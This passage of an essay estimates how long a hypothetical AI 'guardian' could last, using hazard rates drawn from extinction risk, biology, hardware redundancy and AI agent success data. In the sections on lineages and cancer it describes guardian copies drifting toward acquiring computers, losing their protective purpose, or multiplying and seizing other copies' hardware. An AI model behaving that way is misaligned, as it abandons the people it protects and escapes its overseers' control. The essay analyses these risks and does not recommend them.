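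For most of these dangers, we can't calculate a hazard by dividing failures by years. With nuclear war, for example, we can learn little even from a few decades of experience. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* estimates the hazard from the rate of close calls and the chance that one escalates, but its catalogue has only eight incidents, so it relies on assumed probabilities. Suppose there were eight close calls in 80 years, or one a decade. If 1 in 100 would escalate, the hazard is 1 in 1,000 a year, and if 1 in 10,000 would, it is 1 in 100,000. We can't tell which rate is right from eight incidents without a war. We can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of escalation is below about 31%.

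The danger also changes over time. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reassessed the risks he had described in 2020. He judged that the risk from climate change was falling, while the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. A guardian might prevent people from building them, but we can't estimate how often it would fail from the record of a world without such weapons.

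### Asteroids and volcanoes

Natural dangers have a much longer record and are easier to extrapolate. Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century, mostly from asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes and perhaps natural pandemics. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so if the risk stayed the same and nobody did anything about it, the total hazard would be 1, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − *e*^−1, or about 63%.

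The 63% is a rough estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. If the true risk were ten times lower, the chance of catastrophe over a million years would be 9.5%, and if the risk were ten times higher, it would be almost certain.

A guardian with a total hazard budget of 0.105 would have to reduce Ord's natural risk by about 90%, even if it faced no other danger. That reduction may well be feasible. Finnveden and colleagues point out that large asteroids and eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for several years. AI systems could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy, and future technology could probably deflect most asteroids.

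However, their argument is about whether an AI civilization would survive, and a guardian has to keep people alive too. If it survived in a nuclear-powered bunker while everyone starved, it would have failed. A guardian would need enough stored food to feed the whole population through years without harvests, or some way to grow food without sunlight. It would also have to maintain these preparations for the tens of thousands of years between disasters.

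Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, checked the natural risk in a different way. Instead of adding up asteroids and volcanoes, they asked how high the extinction rate could be if our species has already survived for 200,000 years:

- At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.
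- At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably lower.
- If we count the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

Even the lowest of these upper limits would allow a 68% chance of extinction over a million years, so our survival so far doesn't show that we could do without a guardian. Other evidence suggests the risk is lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, which gives roughly a 3% chance of one in any million years.

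All these limits assume that natural risks have not increased, but human activity can make a natural event more dangerous. The researchers mention a small asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack, and a local disease that modern travel spreads around the world.

### We only see histories that we survived

Another problem with using our own survival as evidence is that everyone who studies the question must find that their own species has survived, whether it was safe or just lucky. If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to calculate the extinction rate. This is an observer selection effect, an extreme form of survivorship bias.

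How much this matters depends on how long a species takes to produce scientists. Suppose it always takes exactly 195,000 years. Any species that can study its past will then have survived at least that long, so only our last 5,000 years would count as evidence about the risk. The limit of 1 in 87,000 would weaken to about 1 in 2,200.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed waiting time implausible. If scientists can appear early by chance, most species that survive a high extinction rate will be ones whose scientists appeared quickly. Suppose a species typically lasts only 1,000 years and its chance of producing scientists is 1 in a million each year. The few species that produce scientists will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they will see a short history. Our history is long, which is evidence that our risk was low. In this model, selection can weaken the limit of 1 in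 87,000 only to about 1 in 53,000.

They also have some evidence that the timing was flexible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This makes a rigid timetable less likely, though it doesn't show how early science could have developed.

The effect hardly matters for empires, because historians can study the ones that fell, but it matters more for a guardian. People who had lived under one for 10,000 years would always find that it had never let humanity die out, even if it had come close many times. The guardian's assessment of itself could be biased in the same way if failure would have prevented it from making the assessment. Inspectors should therefore count smaller failures that leave witnesses, such as an epidemic that the guardian stopped a month too late.

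### Calendar time and machine time

The hazard rates so far have all been per calendar year, but some dangers may depend on how much happens in a year. Finnveden and colleagues argue that most wars and shifts of power come from social processes and technological progress, both of which faster thinking would speed up. If AI systems ran a whole society at 1,000 times human speed, one year might contain as many political crises as a millennium of human history.

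An empire's half-life of 207 years would then shrink to about 11 weeks of calendar time. A million calendar years would be a billion years of machine time. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, a guardian's chance of failing in each machine year would have to be about 1 in 9.5 billion. If human history is a guide to politics between AI systems, this makes the comparison with empires far worse for the guardian.

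Slight evidence suggests that institutions don't rise and fall on a fixed schedule. Roman and colleagues fit the same type of curve to empires that lasted for centuries and to wartime empires, such as Napoleonic France, that collapsed within a few years. But the wartime empires didn't simply go through the same process faster. In the fitted curves, the burden that drags an empire down grows by about 7% a year for Britain and only about 3% a year for Nazi Germany. The curve's shape also depends on three adjustable numbers, so it could fit many different rises and falls.

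The right measure of time probably depends on the danger. Calendar time suits natural hazards such as asteroids, which don't arrive sooner when a computer thinks faster. The risks from learning, self-modification and conflict between AI systems depend more on the number of decisions and changes, so machine time suits them better. The right measure for hacking depends on whether the hackers have fast AI systems of their own.

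Speed could also help. If astronomers discovered an asteroid ten years before impact, a guardian running 1,000 times faster than a person would have 10,000 years of thinking time, although it couldn't build rockets 1,000 times faster. It could also limit its exposure by making few changes and thinking quickly only in emergencies. This would work only if it could stop everyone else from running faster rivals.

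### One bad century

Since only the total hazard matters, a short dangerous period can add more to it than all the other years combined. The table divides a guardian's million years into its first century, when people are still learning how to build and control it, and the 999,900 years after that.

| Yearly hazard in the first century | Yearly hazard afterwards | First century's share of the total hazard | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
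|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 298 | 1 in 298 | 0.01% | 10^−1457 |
| 1 in 298 | 1 in 1 million | 25% | 26% |
| 1 in 298 | 1 in 100 million | 97% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 91% | 89.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 50% | 98% |

A guardian could begin with the same hazard as an empire and still have a 71% chance of lasting a million years, if its hazard later fell to 1 in 100 million. In that case almost all the danger would be in the first 100 years, so a small improvement in the initial design would help more than a large improvement later. But the table gives us no reason to expect the hazard to fall that far.

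Forethought describes one way a hazard might fall so far. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen of these periods would cover a million years. To have a 90% chance of surviving them all, the government could face about a 0.6% chance of failure in each. That means a hazard of about 1 in 1,600 a year in the first decade, far less demanding than 1 in 9.5 million. By the last period, however, the hazard would have to be about 1 in 106 million a year, and a single danger that didn't shrink fast enough could make the plan fail.

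The bad period needn't come at the beginning. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, about the same as Ord's estimate of the risk from natural dangers over 300 years.

Suppose a guardian's yearly hazard is 1 in 100 million for a million years, except during one century when a new kind of weapon raises it to 1 in 100. That century lowers the guardian's chance of surviving the full million years from 99% to 36%. If the century could fall anywhere in that period, a record as long as recorded human history would have only about a 0.5% chance of including it.

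## What do organisms, species and lineages show?

Fossils cover a far longer period than written history and show that some forms of life have lasted as long as a guardian might have to. Few animals live for more than a century, but a species typically lasts a million years or more, and life has lasted more than 3.5 billion. How encouraging this is depends on whether a guardian is most like an animal, a species or life as a whole.

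### Animals that don't seem to age

In the nineteenth century Benjamin Gompertz worked out from records of human deaths that an adult's risk of dying grows exponentially with age. A later version of his rule, the Gompertz-Makeham law, gives the hazard at age *t* as

*h*(*t*) = α*e*^(β*t*) + γ

Here α is the initial risk from ageing, β is the rate at which it grows, and γ is a constant risk from outside causes such as accidents. In people, the risk from ageing doubles every 7 to 8.5 years, according to *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age* (Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein, 2018).

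Exponential growth soon makes even a very low hazard high. Suppose a guardian began with a hazard of 1 in 10 billion a year, about a thousand times lower than the constant hazard that would give it a 90% chance of lasting a million years. If its hazard doubled every eight years, its half-life would be only about 233 years. To have that 90% chance, its hazard could double no more than about once every 76,000 years.

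Many species don't follow Gompertz's rule. *Diversity Of Ageing Across The Tree Of Life* (Jones et al., 2014) compares 46 species, including mammals, invertebrates, plants and an alga. Mortality rises with age in some, stays level in others, and falls in a few. An old desert tortoise, for example, is less likely to die in the next year than a young one.

The naked mole-rat, a mouse-sized African rodent, may not age. Ruby and colleagues analysed the records of 3,299 captive animals and found that the risk of dying never exceeded about 1 in 10,000 a day and didn't rise with age. Critics objected that some of the colony's early records were missing, a problem that also affects lists of ancient states. The researchers left out the years in question and got the same result in *Response to comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'* (2019). They got it again in *Five years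 later, with double the demographic data* (2024), which estimates that about 55% of the animals that reach adulthood are still alive at 35. Biologists would expect a species of this body weight to have a maximum lifespan of about eight years.

The averages could still hide some ageing. Breeding animals had a risk of death 5 to 10 times lower than the others, and they made up a growing share of the older animals. In the 2018 data, the researchers could show a level risk for breeders and non-breeders separately only up to the age of about five and a half. The Damaraland mole-rat, a relative that also lives in colonies, does age.

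The evidence is stronger for *Hydra*, a tiny freshwater relative of the jellyfish. *Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra* (Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues, 2015) reports that mortality stayed constant with age in 2,256 *Hydra* observed for a combined 3.9 million days, or about 10,700 years. According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Forever young* (2015), a *Hydra* has a 0.6% chance of dying each year. It replaces all its cells every four weeks, removing damaged ones before they accumulate.

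But an animal that doesn't age can still die. At 0.6% a year, half of a group of *Hydra* would be dead after about 115 years and 95% after 500. The chance of one lasting a million years would be about 10^−2600. A *Hydra* is nearly twice as likely to die in a given year as one of Ciliberti's empires was to end. In the two safest of the 12 groups, 5% would survive for 3,000 years, which still implies a 10^−434 chance of lasting a million.

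These animals were also very sheltered, since staff fed each one by hand in its own dish, with no predators. The researchers didn't count accidental deaths, such as when a *Hydra* stuck to the lid and dried out. In the wild, *Hydra* have short lives. A related species starts to age in cold water, and *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis* (2025) confirms this for animals kept at 10°C. A guardian that showed no sign of ageing in tests might likewise start to age in untested conditions.

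### Plants that are thousands of years old

Some plants live much longer than any animal by copying themselves. A quaking aspen sends up new trunks from its roots, so one seed can grow into a forest of nearly identical trees, which biologists call a clone. The clone can survive as long as it replaces its trunks faster than they die.

The most famous clone is Pando, in Utah, which has about 47,000 trunks. *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando* estimates that it is between 12,000 and 37,000 years old. Both reviewers doubt that the paper's data can support a date, partly because the researchers may have missed 80% of the real mutations, or mistaken errors for mutations in 80% of cases. Yu, Renton and colleagues (2024), in *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, used a better-tested method to date eelgrass. They calibrated it on plants known to be 4 and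 17 years old, and found clones up to 1,403 years old.

Old clones can lose abilities that they aren't using. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010), in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, studied 20 male aspen clones in British Columbia, the oldest of which may have been about 10,000 years old. Older clones produced less viable pollen, and the oldest had lost more than three quarters of its pollen fertility. This is probably because a clone spreads through its roots. Healthier parts of the clone outgrow any part with a mutation that slows root growth, but a mutation that damages only pollen doesn't slow the clone's spread, so nothing removes it.

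A guardian could lose rarely used abilities in the same way. If it fought off hackers every day, it would soon discover a fault in its defences against them, but a fault in its system for deflecting asteroids could go unnoticed for 100,000 years.

### How long species last

Species are the first candidates in this comparison that last about as long as a guardian would need to. BioNumbers' *Time that a recognized taxa in the fossil record lives* gives a range of 1 to 10 million years. Live Science's *How long do most species last before going extinct?* cites averages of 1 to 2 million years for mammals and 5 to 10 million for invertebrates, and a separate estimate of 3.21 million for mammals of the past 65 million years. If a guardian had the same constant hazard as one of these species, its prospects would be:

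| Average duration of the species | Chance of lasting 1 million years | Chance of lasting 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years (low estimate for mammals) | 37% | 10^−434 |
| 3.21 million years (mammals of the past 65 million years) | 73% | 10^−135 |
| 10 million years (high estimate for invertebrates) | 90% | 10^−43 |

A guardian as durable as the longest-lasting of these groups would therefore just meet the 90% standard for a million years, but it would have almost no chance of lasting as long as the Earth may stay habitable.

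The durations are rough, and they share some errors with the records of states. Most fossils come from common and widespread species, according to *Extinctions in the Fossil Record*, and researchers can rarely date them to within 1,000 years. A species that lived in one valley for 5,000 years would probably leave no trace, so the averages may be too long. But a species usually exists for some time before its first known fossil and after its last, which makes the recorded durations too short.

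### Does a species get safer with age?

In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), the biologist Leigh Van Valen restated his 1973 finding that, among groups of organisms with similar ways of life, a group's chance of extinction hardly depended on how long it had already existed. Some kinds of organism did die out faster than others.

Van Valen's explanation was that species are always competing. If foxes get faster, rabbits have to get faster too, and neither ends up any safer. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Ciliberti explains the constant hazard of empires in much the same way.

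In *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, Žliobaitė (2024) tested the rule on fossil mammal species, and it held in all six of the largest orders. One exception was the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives, whose species seemed to become more vulnerable with age. Žliobaitė suspects that this may be an artefact of researchers being too eager to divide human fossils into separate species. Historians create a similar problem when they split one state into several entries.

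Other studies have found that age does matter, but they disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk of extinction. In many groups of marine animals, older genera (a genus is a group of closely related species) were more likely to survive an extinction. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested whether this happens because genera get tougher over time or because the weak ones die first. They built a model in which each genus has a random, fixed level of toughness. In each of 84 extinctions, the model removes as many genera as the fossil record shows, mostly the weaker ones, though luck plays a large part.

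The model's survival rates closely matched the real ones, with a correlation of 0.95. Letting toughness rise or fall with age hardly improved the fit, and the best-fitting trend was close to zero. So old genera seem to be safer because the fragile ones have already died out, which may also be why old firms are safer.

In some crises, however, being old was a disadvantage. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports that older dinosaur species were more likely to die out during the group's last few million years, but not in the period before that. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports the same pattern for insects in the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, and suggests that the old groups had adapted to conditions that were disappearing. The insect study found no effect of age in calmer periods, but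 its estimates for those periods are too imprecise to rule one out.

Tikhonov and colleagues also found two fairly mild extinctions that removed only 12% and 14% of genera but killed an unusually large number of very old ones. These old genera had survived much worse disasters, though those may have been of a different kind.

### How life has lasted for billions of years

About 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, yet life has continued because species also split into new ones. Suppose each species has a 1 in 1 million chance of dying out each year and a 1.1 in 1 million chance of splitting in two. The chance that a species and all its descendants eventually die out is then 1/1.1, or about 91%. But starting with 50 such species, the chance that all of them and their descendants die out is (1/1.1)^50, or less than 1%. A lineage can therefore last indefinitely even though each species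 in it will probably be gone within a few million years.

This calculation assumes that species die out independently. A disaster that killed everything at once would end the lineage no matter how many species it had. Life has avoided this partly because its species differ in what they need. Bacteria deep underground don't need sunlight, so an asteroid winter that starved every large animal wouldn't kill them. Life on Earth is also a single case, and nobody would be here to study it if it had ended.

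A guardian could copy itself too, but copying with variation doesn't preserve a purpose. The ancestors of whales walked on land, but whales lost that ability. The traits that persist in a lineage are those that help its members leave more descendants. Suppose thousands of guardians made slightly different copies of themselves, and those that acquired more computers made more copies. After enough generations, most guardians would be very good at acquiring computers, whether or not they still protected anyone.

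The best counterexample is the machinery that cells use to make proteins, which has done the same job for billions of years. It persists because a cell that can't make proteins soon dies. Selection could preserve a guardian's purpose in the same way if any copy that stopped protecting people were quickly shut down. But most of the catastrophes a guardian is meant to prevent would happen rarely or never, so a copy could lose the ability or the desire to prevent them and still survive for a very long time. Somebody would have to keep testing the copies and removing the bad ones, so the purpose would last only as long as the testers did.

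Selection also needs competitors, and a singleton by definition has none with comparable power. A world with many independent guardians would have more chances to replace a bad one, but the guardians might also fight each other.

### Hanson's argument about generalist species

Hanson's warning about world government is part of a wider claim that complex systems decay as they adapt. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he considers generalist species, which can live in many different conditions, a clear exception. If all species gradually lost their ability to adapt, life would have become steadily worse at coping with change and eventually died out. If only species in a few unchanging refuges had escaped this decay, everything alive today would descend from them, but Hanson sees no sign of either outcome.

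Hanson then asks why individual animals still age. He argues that if bodies could prevent decay with few resources, evolution would have produced ones that did, so they probably can't. Lineages that didn't spend the many resources needed to prevent decay may have done well for a while, but they died out and left only those that did. Artificial systems that don't decay may therefore take far more resources than people expect, and he thinks those who imagine an eternal superintelligence have overlooked this.

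Fossil evidence supports the claim that generalists last longer. *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera* links long survival to living in a wide range of environments. Large numbers alone may not be enough, since *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* finds no link between abundance and survival in marine plankton. But generalists could last longer without being any better at resisting decay, because a species that lives on three continents can survive a drought on one of them.

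Tikhonov and colleagues' results are a more direct test, because decay should make genera less tough as they age. They found no such trend, which fits Hanson's view that lineages can avoid decay. However, their data include specialists as well as generalists. Specialists may not decay either, and may just be easier to kill than generalists.

His argument about the resources needed for maintenance is weaker. The standard explanation for ageing, which Ally and colleagues summarise, is that natural selection has little effect on what happens late in life. Most wild mice die of hunger, cold or predators long before they could grow old, so a mutation that would harm a five-year-old mouse can spread freely. Mice therefore gain little from preventing ageing, and we can't infer from the fact that they age how many resources prevention would take. Naked mole-rats, which are much safer in their tunnels,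 seem to have avoided most ageing. A guardian would gain far more from a long life than a mouse, so it could justify putting far more resources into maintenance.

Even so, a guardian couldn't become durable the way Hanson thinks lineages did, through most of them dying out. If 99 guardians had to fail for every one that lasted, and each had sole charge of humanity's safety, people might not survive long enough to find a durable one. Trial and error would be much safer if each guardian had a small job, such as watching for new diseases in one region, and others were ready to take over.

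### When growth turns on the body

Cancer shows how a system for growth and repair can destroy the body it is supposed to maintain. An animal's cells have to divide for it to grow and heal. Each division can introduce mutations, and some of these disable the controls that limit further division. Cells that inherit these mutations outgrow their neighbours, so natural selection inside the body favours them, even though they may eventually kill the animal.

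The cancer can even outlive the patient. Henrietta Lacks died of cervical cancer in 1951, and laboratories around the world still grow cells from her tumour. If we judged only by how long something lasts, those cells would count as a great success, and so could an AI guardian that no longer protected anyone.

Spare copies reduce the risk of losing every copy by accident, but they make this kind of failure more likely. Suppose a guardian consists of 10,000 copies, and each has a 1 in a billion chance per year of developing a fault that makes it multiply without limit and take over the others' computers. The chance that at least one copy develops the fault is then about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is about 95 times the highest rate that would allow a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

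Bodies have defences against cancer. Many damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system kills others. In plants, rigid walls hold cells in place, so tumours rarely spread. Engineers could imitate plants by tying each copy of a guardian to its own hardware and preventing it from making new copies. But hardware wears out, so some other system would still have to make replacements, and a fault in that system could spread to every copy it made.

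## What do machines and digital systems show?

Engineers can replace any part of a machine and copy its software exactly, which nobody can do with an animal or an empire. An AI guardian could be maintained in the same way. A single computer rarely lasts more than a decade or two, but a group of computers that replaces failed machines could in theory run for millions of years. This assumes that the computers mostly fail independently, which real computers often don't.

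### The bathtub curve

Engineers often describe a machine's hazard with a bathtub curve. The hazard starts high because some units leave the factory with a bad chip or a cracked joint, and it drops as those units fail. It then stays low and roughly level for years, when most failures are accidents, and climbs as parts wear out. In a Weibull distribution, the shape parameter is below 1 in the first phase, about 1 in the second and above 1 in the third.

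Manufacturers' figures usually describe the flat middle of the curve. Makers of hard disks have long quoted an average time to failure of a million hours (about 114 years) or more. A figure of a million hours means that slightly under 1% of fairly new disks should fail each year, not that a disk bought today will probably work in 2140.

Disks do worse than that in real use. Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk Failures in the Real World*, collected records for about 100,000 drives and found that customers often replaced 2–4% a year, and up to 13% on some systems. Some of the replaced drives may still have worked. The replacement rate also rose steadily with age, without the long flat stretch that the bathtub curve predicts. In *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso (2007) found that about 1.7% of Google's drives failed in their first year, compared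 with over 8% a year for three-year-old drives.

A guardian could test new parts before relying on them and replace old ones before they wore out, which would keep its failure rate near the bottom of the curve but still above zero. If a computer site had a constant 1% chance of loss each year, its chance of lasting a million years would be about 10^−4365.

### Copies need repair

Spare copies help surprisingly little if nobody replaces the ones that fail. Suppose a guardian keeps its data at several sites, each with a 1% chance of failing each year. On average, a single site lasts 100 years, the last of three sites fails after about 183 years, and the last of a million fails after only about 1,440 years. The gain is small because nearly two thirds of the remaining sites fail every century.

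Repair makes the data last much longer. If a new site replaces each lost one by the end of the year, the guardian loses its data only when every site fails in the same year. For three independent sites, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, the risk is 0.01³, or 1 in a million a year, which gives the data a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A fourth such site lowers the risk to 1 in 100 million a year and raises the chance of lasting a million years to 99%.

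Faster repair can make the fourth site unnecessary. If replacing a failed site takes a month instead of a year, all three sites would have to fail in the same month, and the yearly risk of that happening is about 1 in 144 million.

### How error correction works

Data can also go wrong without anyone noticing, for example when radiation flips a stored 0 to a 1. With three copies, a computer can take a majority vote on each bit. If each copy of a bit is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

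Error-correcting codes need less space than full copies. In a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, three check bits protect four bits of data, for a total of seven bits, while three full copies would use twelve. Each check bit records whether a different group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If any one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. Three checks can produce eight patterns, one for each bit and one for no error.

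*AGI and Lock-in* relies on the noisy-channel theorem, a more general result. It implies that for long enough messages, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as desired. If 1% of bits flip at random, the theoretical minimum is about 9% extra storage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that a guardian's values could be stored for millions or billions of years with almost no chance of an error.

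This works only if something keeps reading the data, correcting it and writing it back. If 1% of the bits flipped each year and nothing corrected them for a century, about 43% would be wrong. Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so almost all of the information would be gone.

### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

A guardian also has to compute, and every step of a computation can add new errors. The device that checks for errors can make mistakes too. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that reliable computation is still possible.

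Suppose three machines each work out the same bit, and a voting device outputs the majority. Each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the voting device reverses its output with probability ε. The chance that the output is wrong is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is 1%, a bit will be wrong about 1.03% of the time, however many such votes it passes through. Without voting, a bit with a 1% chance of flipping at each step would be hardly more reliable than a coin toss after 300 steps. But if the voting devices err more than one time in six, they add errors faster than they remove them, and the bit's reliability still falls towards that of a coin toss. Von Neumann's full design carries each signal on a large bundle of wires, so that most of the wires are almost always right.

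Running reliably for much longer would take little extra hardware. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A guardian performing 10^18 operations a year would need only about a third more redundancy to run reliably for a million years than for one year.

### When every copy fails at once

All of this depends on errors being independent. Finnveden and colleagues think this is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer damages every bit in it, and no error-correcting code can recover them. They propose spreading copies around the world. The guardian's lifespan then depends almost entirely on how often something destroys every copy at once.

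Suppose each site still has a 1% yearly chance of loss, but 1% of those losses destroy every site at once. The yearly risk of losing everything is then at least 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, however many copies there are.

| Sites | Yearly risk if losses are independent | Chance of lasting 1 million years | Yearly risk if 1% of losses are shared | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
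| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−43 | 1 in 5,050 | 10^−86 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1 in 9,900 | 10^−44 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−43 |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | effectively 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−43 |

A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year has a half-life of about 6,900 years. That is longer than recorded history, but the system's chance of surviving a million years is close to zero.

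The 1% is only an example, but it is at the low end of the range that safety engineers commonly assume for duplicated equipment. They call the shared proportion the beta factor and usually put it between 1% and 10%. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, no more than about 1 in 95,000 of a site's losses could be shared. A guardian could also make each site safer, which would reduce shared losses if it prevented their causes.

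Using different software at each site should help, but probably less than one would hope. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write the same program separately, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than if their faults were independent. People who work separately can still find the same part of a problem difficult.

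A worldwide outage in 2024 showed how a shared fault can disable computers and their backups together. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its software on Windows computers. The software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed an estimated 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries lost the use of their systems. The computers had different owners, buildings and power supplies, but a spare computer gave an airport no protection if it ran the same software.

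CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update within about 80 minutes, but many computers crashed before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. They could do this because the fault affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers and did not affect the technicians themselves. If an AI guardian ran the same software everywhere, one fault might disable every copy, leaving none to carry out the repair.

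Sending an update to a few machines first would catch a fault that shows up immediately, but not one that appears later. Many older programs store the time as a 32-bit count of the seconds since 1970, and that count will overflow on 19 January 2038. Every copy that still has the fault will reach the limit in the same second, after decades of working normally.

### The Voyager probes

The two Voyager space probes, which NASA launched in 1977, were still operating in late 2026. Few machines have worked for that long without anyone touching them. Voyager 1 passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November, so engineers now wait two days for a reply to any command.

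The probes have needed redundancy and repair to last this long. The National Academies' *Keeping Voyager Alive* (2026) reports that damaged memory stopped Voyager 1 from sending usable data in November 2023. Engineers divided up the affected software and moved it to other parts of the memory, and readable data returned in April 2024. In October 2026, Voyager 1's signal disappeared for two days. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had switched on automatically, though engineers were still investigating why the signal was lost.

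Neither method can replace the probes' fuel. Each probe gets its electricity from decaying plutonium and loses about 4 watts a year. In September 2026 engineers replaced three devices on Voyager 1 with others that use less power, without which they might have had to turn off another scientific instrument by the summer of 2027. The same change on Voyager 2 should keep its three instruments running for at least another year, according to JPL's *NASA Engineers Help Prolong Voyager 2’s Science Mission* (2026). Palicha's *Endless voyage* lists freezing fuel lines and clogged thrusters among the other dangers to Voyager 1. NASA expects Voyager 1 to keep working until at least 2027, according to Howell's *What's next for NASA interstellar Voyager 1 probe* (2026).

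The Voyagers are famous partly because they lasted, so they aren't a fair sample of spacecraft. Even if they were, 98 years of combined service without a loss would show only that each one's yearly risk of being lost was probably below about 1 in 33. That limit wouldn't apply to the years ahead, when their power will run out.

Each probe also carries a gold-plated record of sounds and images that may remain readable for about a billion years. The record could last millions of times longer than the working spacecraft because it only has to stay intact. For the same reason, Finnveden and colleagues' claim about storage is easier to believe than a claim that a guardian could keep working for that long.

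### Old files and old software

Data can survive intact and still be useless if nothing can read it. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, a survey of England, by making a digital survey of British life, stored on special laser discs. By 2002 anyone who knew medieval Latin could still read the original book, but very few working disc players were left, and researchers had to write an emulator, a program that imitates the original computer, to use the digital survey.

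That may have been an unusual case, because hardly anyone else used those discs. In *Formats over Time*, Jackson (2012) analysed more than 2.5 billion files collected from British websites between 1996 and 2010. Their formats rarely became obsolete, apparently because enough people used them to make continued support worthwhile. But 14 years is a short time, and an AI guardian's internal formats might have only one user.

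A guardian could consult its original version only if it had a machine that could still run it. If it had to build a new emulator every 20 years, it would build 50,000 in a million years. For a 90% chance that none introduced a disastrous error, each could have at most a 1 in 475,000 chance of introducing one, even if nothing else could go wrong. Keeping the original data unchanged would make errors easier to find, because engineers could run the same test on the old and new emulators and compare the results.

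Software doesn't wear out the way a disk does. A program that nobody changes will give the same output for the same input in 10,000 years, if it still has a working computer to run on. But the world changes, so programmers have to change the program, and they introduce new faults when they do.

Two studies examined a large telephone switching system that programmers had modified for many years. In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, Graves, Karr and colleagues (2000) found that the number of times programmers had changed a piece of code predicted its faults better than its length did. A module whose code was on average a year older than that of an otherwise similar module had about a third fewer faults. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) found that changes to the system involved more files over time, a sign that its parts had become harder to change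 separately.

Old code can be safer than new code even as the whole system becomes harder to maintain. A guardian could leave its most important code alone, but only if that code didn't have to handle anything new. The guardian's goals can also change because of what it learns, even if its stored code stays correct, and error correction doesn't address that danger.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

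AI agents are the existing machines most like a guardian. They carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing a program. The research organisation METR measures an agent by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) asked whether agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. They might do so if a task consists of many small steps and failing any one ruins the attempt. If the rate were constant, the time horizon would be a half-life. An agent that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

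If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, had an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks and a time horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord found that a constant hazard fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. He compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test.

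People didn't fit the pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would therefore predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. But Ord points out that combining people of different abilities would produce the same result even if each person had a constant hazard.

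In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind about the agents and accepted a new analysis that fitted Weibull distributions to METR's data. The shape parameter was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Both values are below 1, which means the hazard fell as a task went on.

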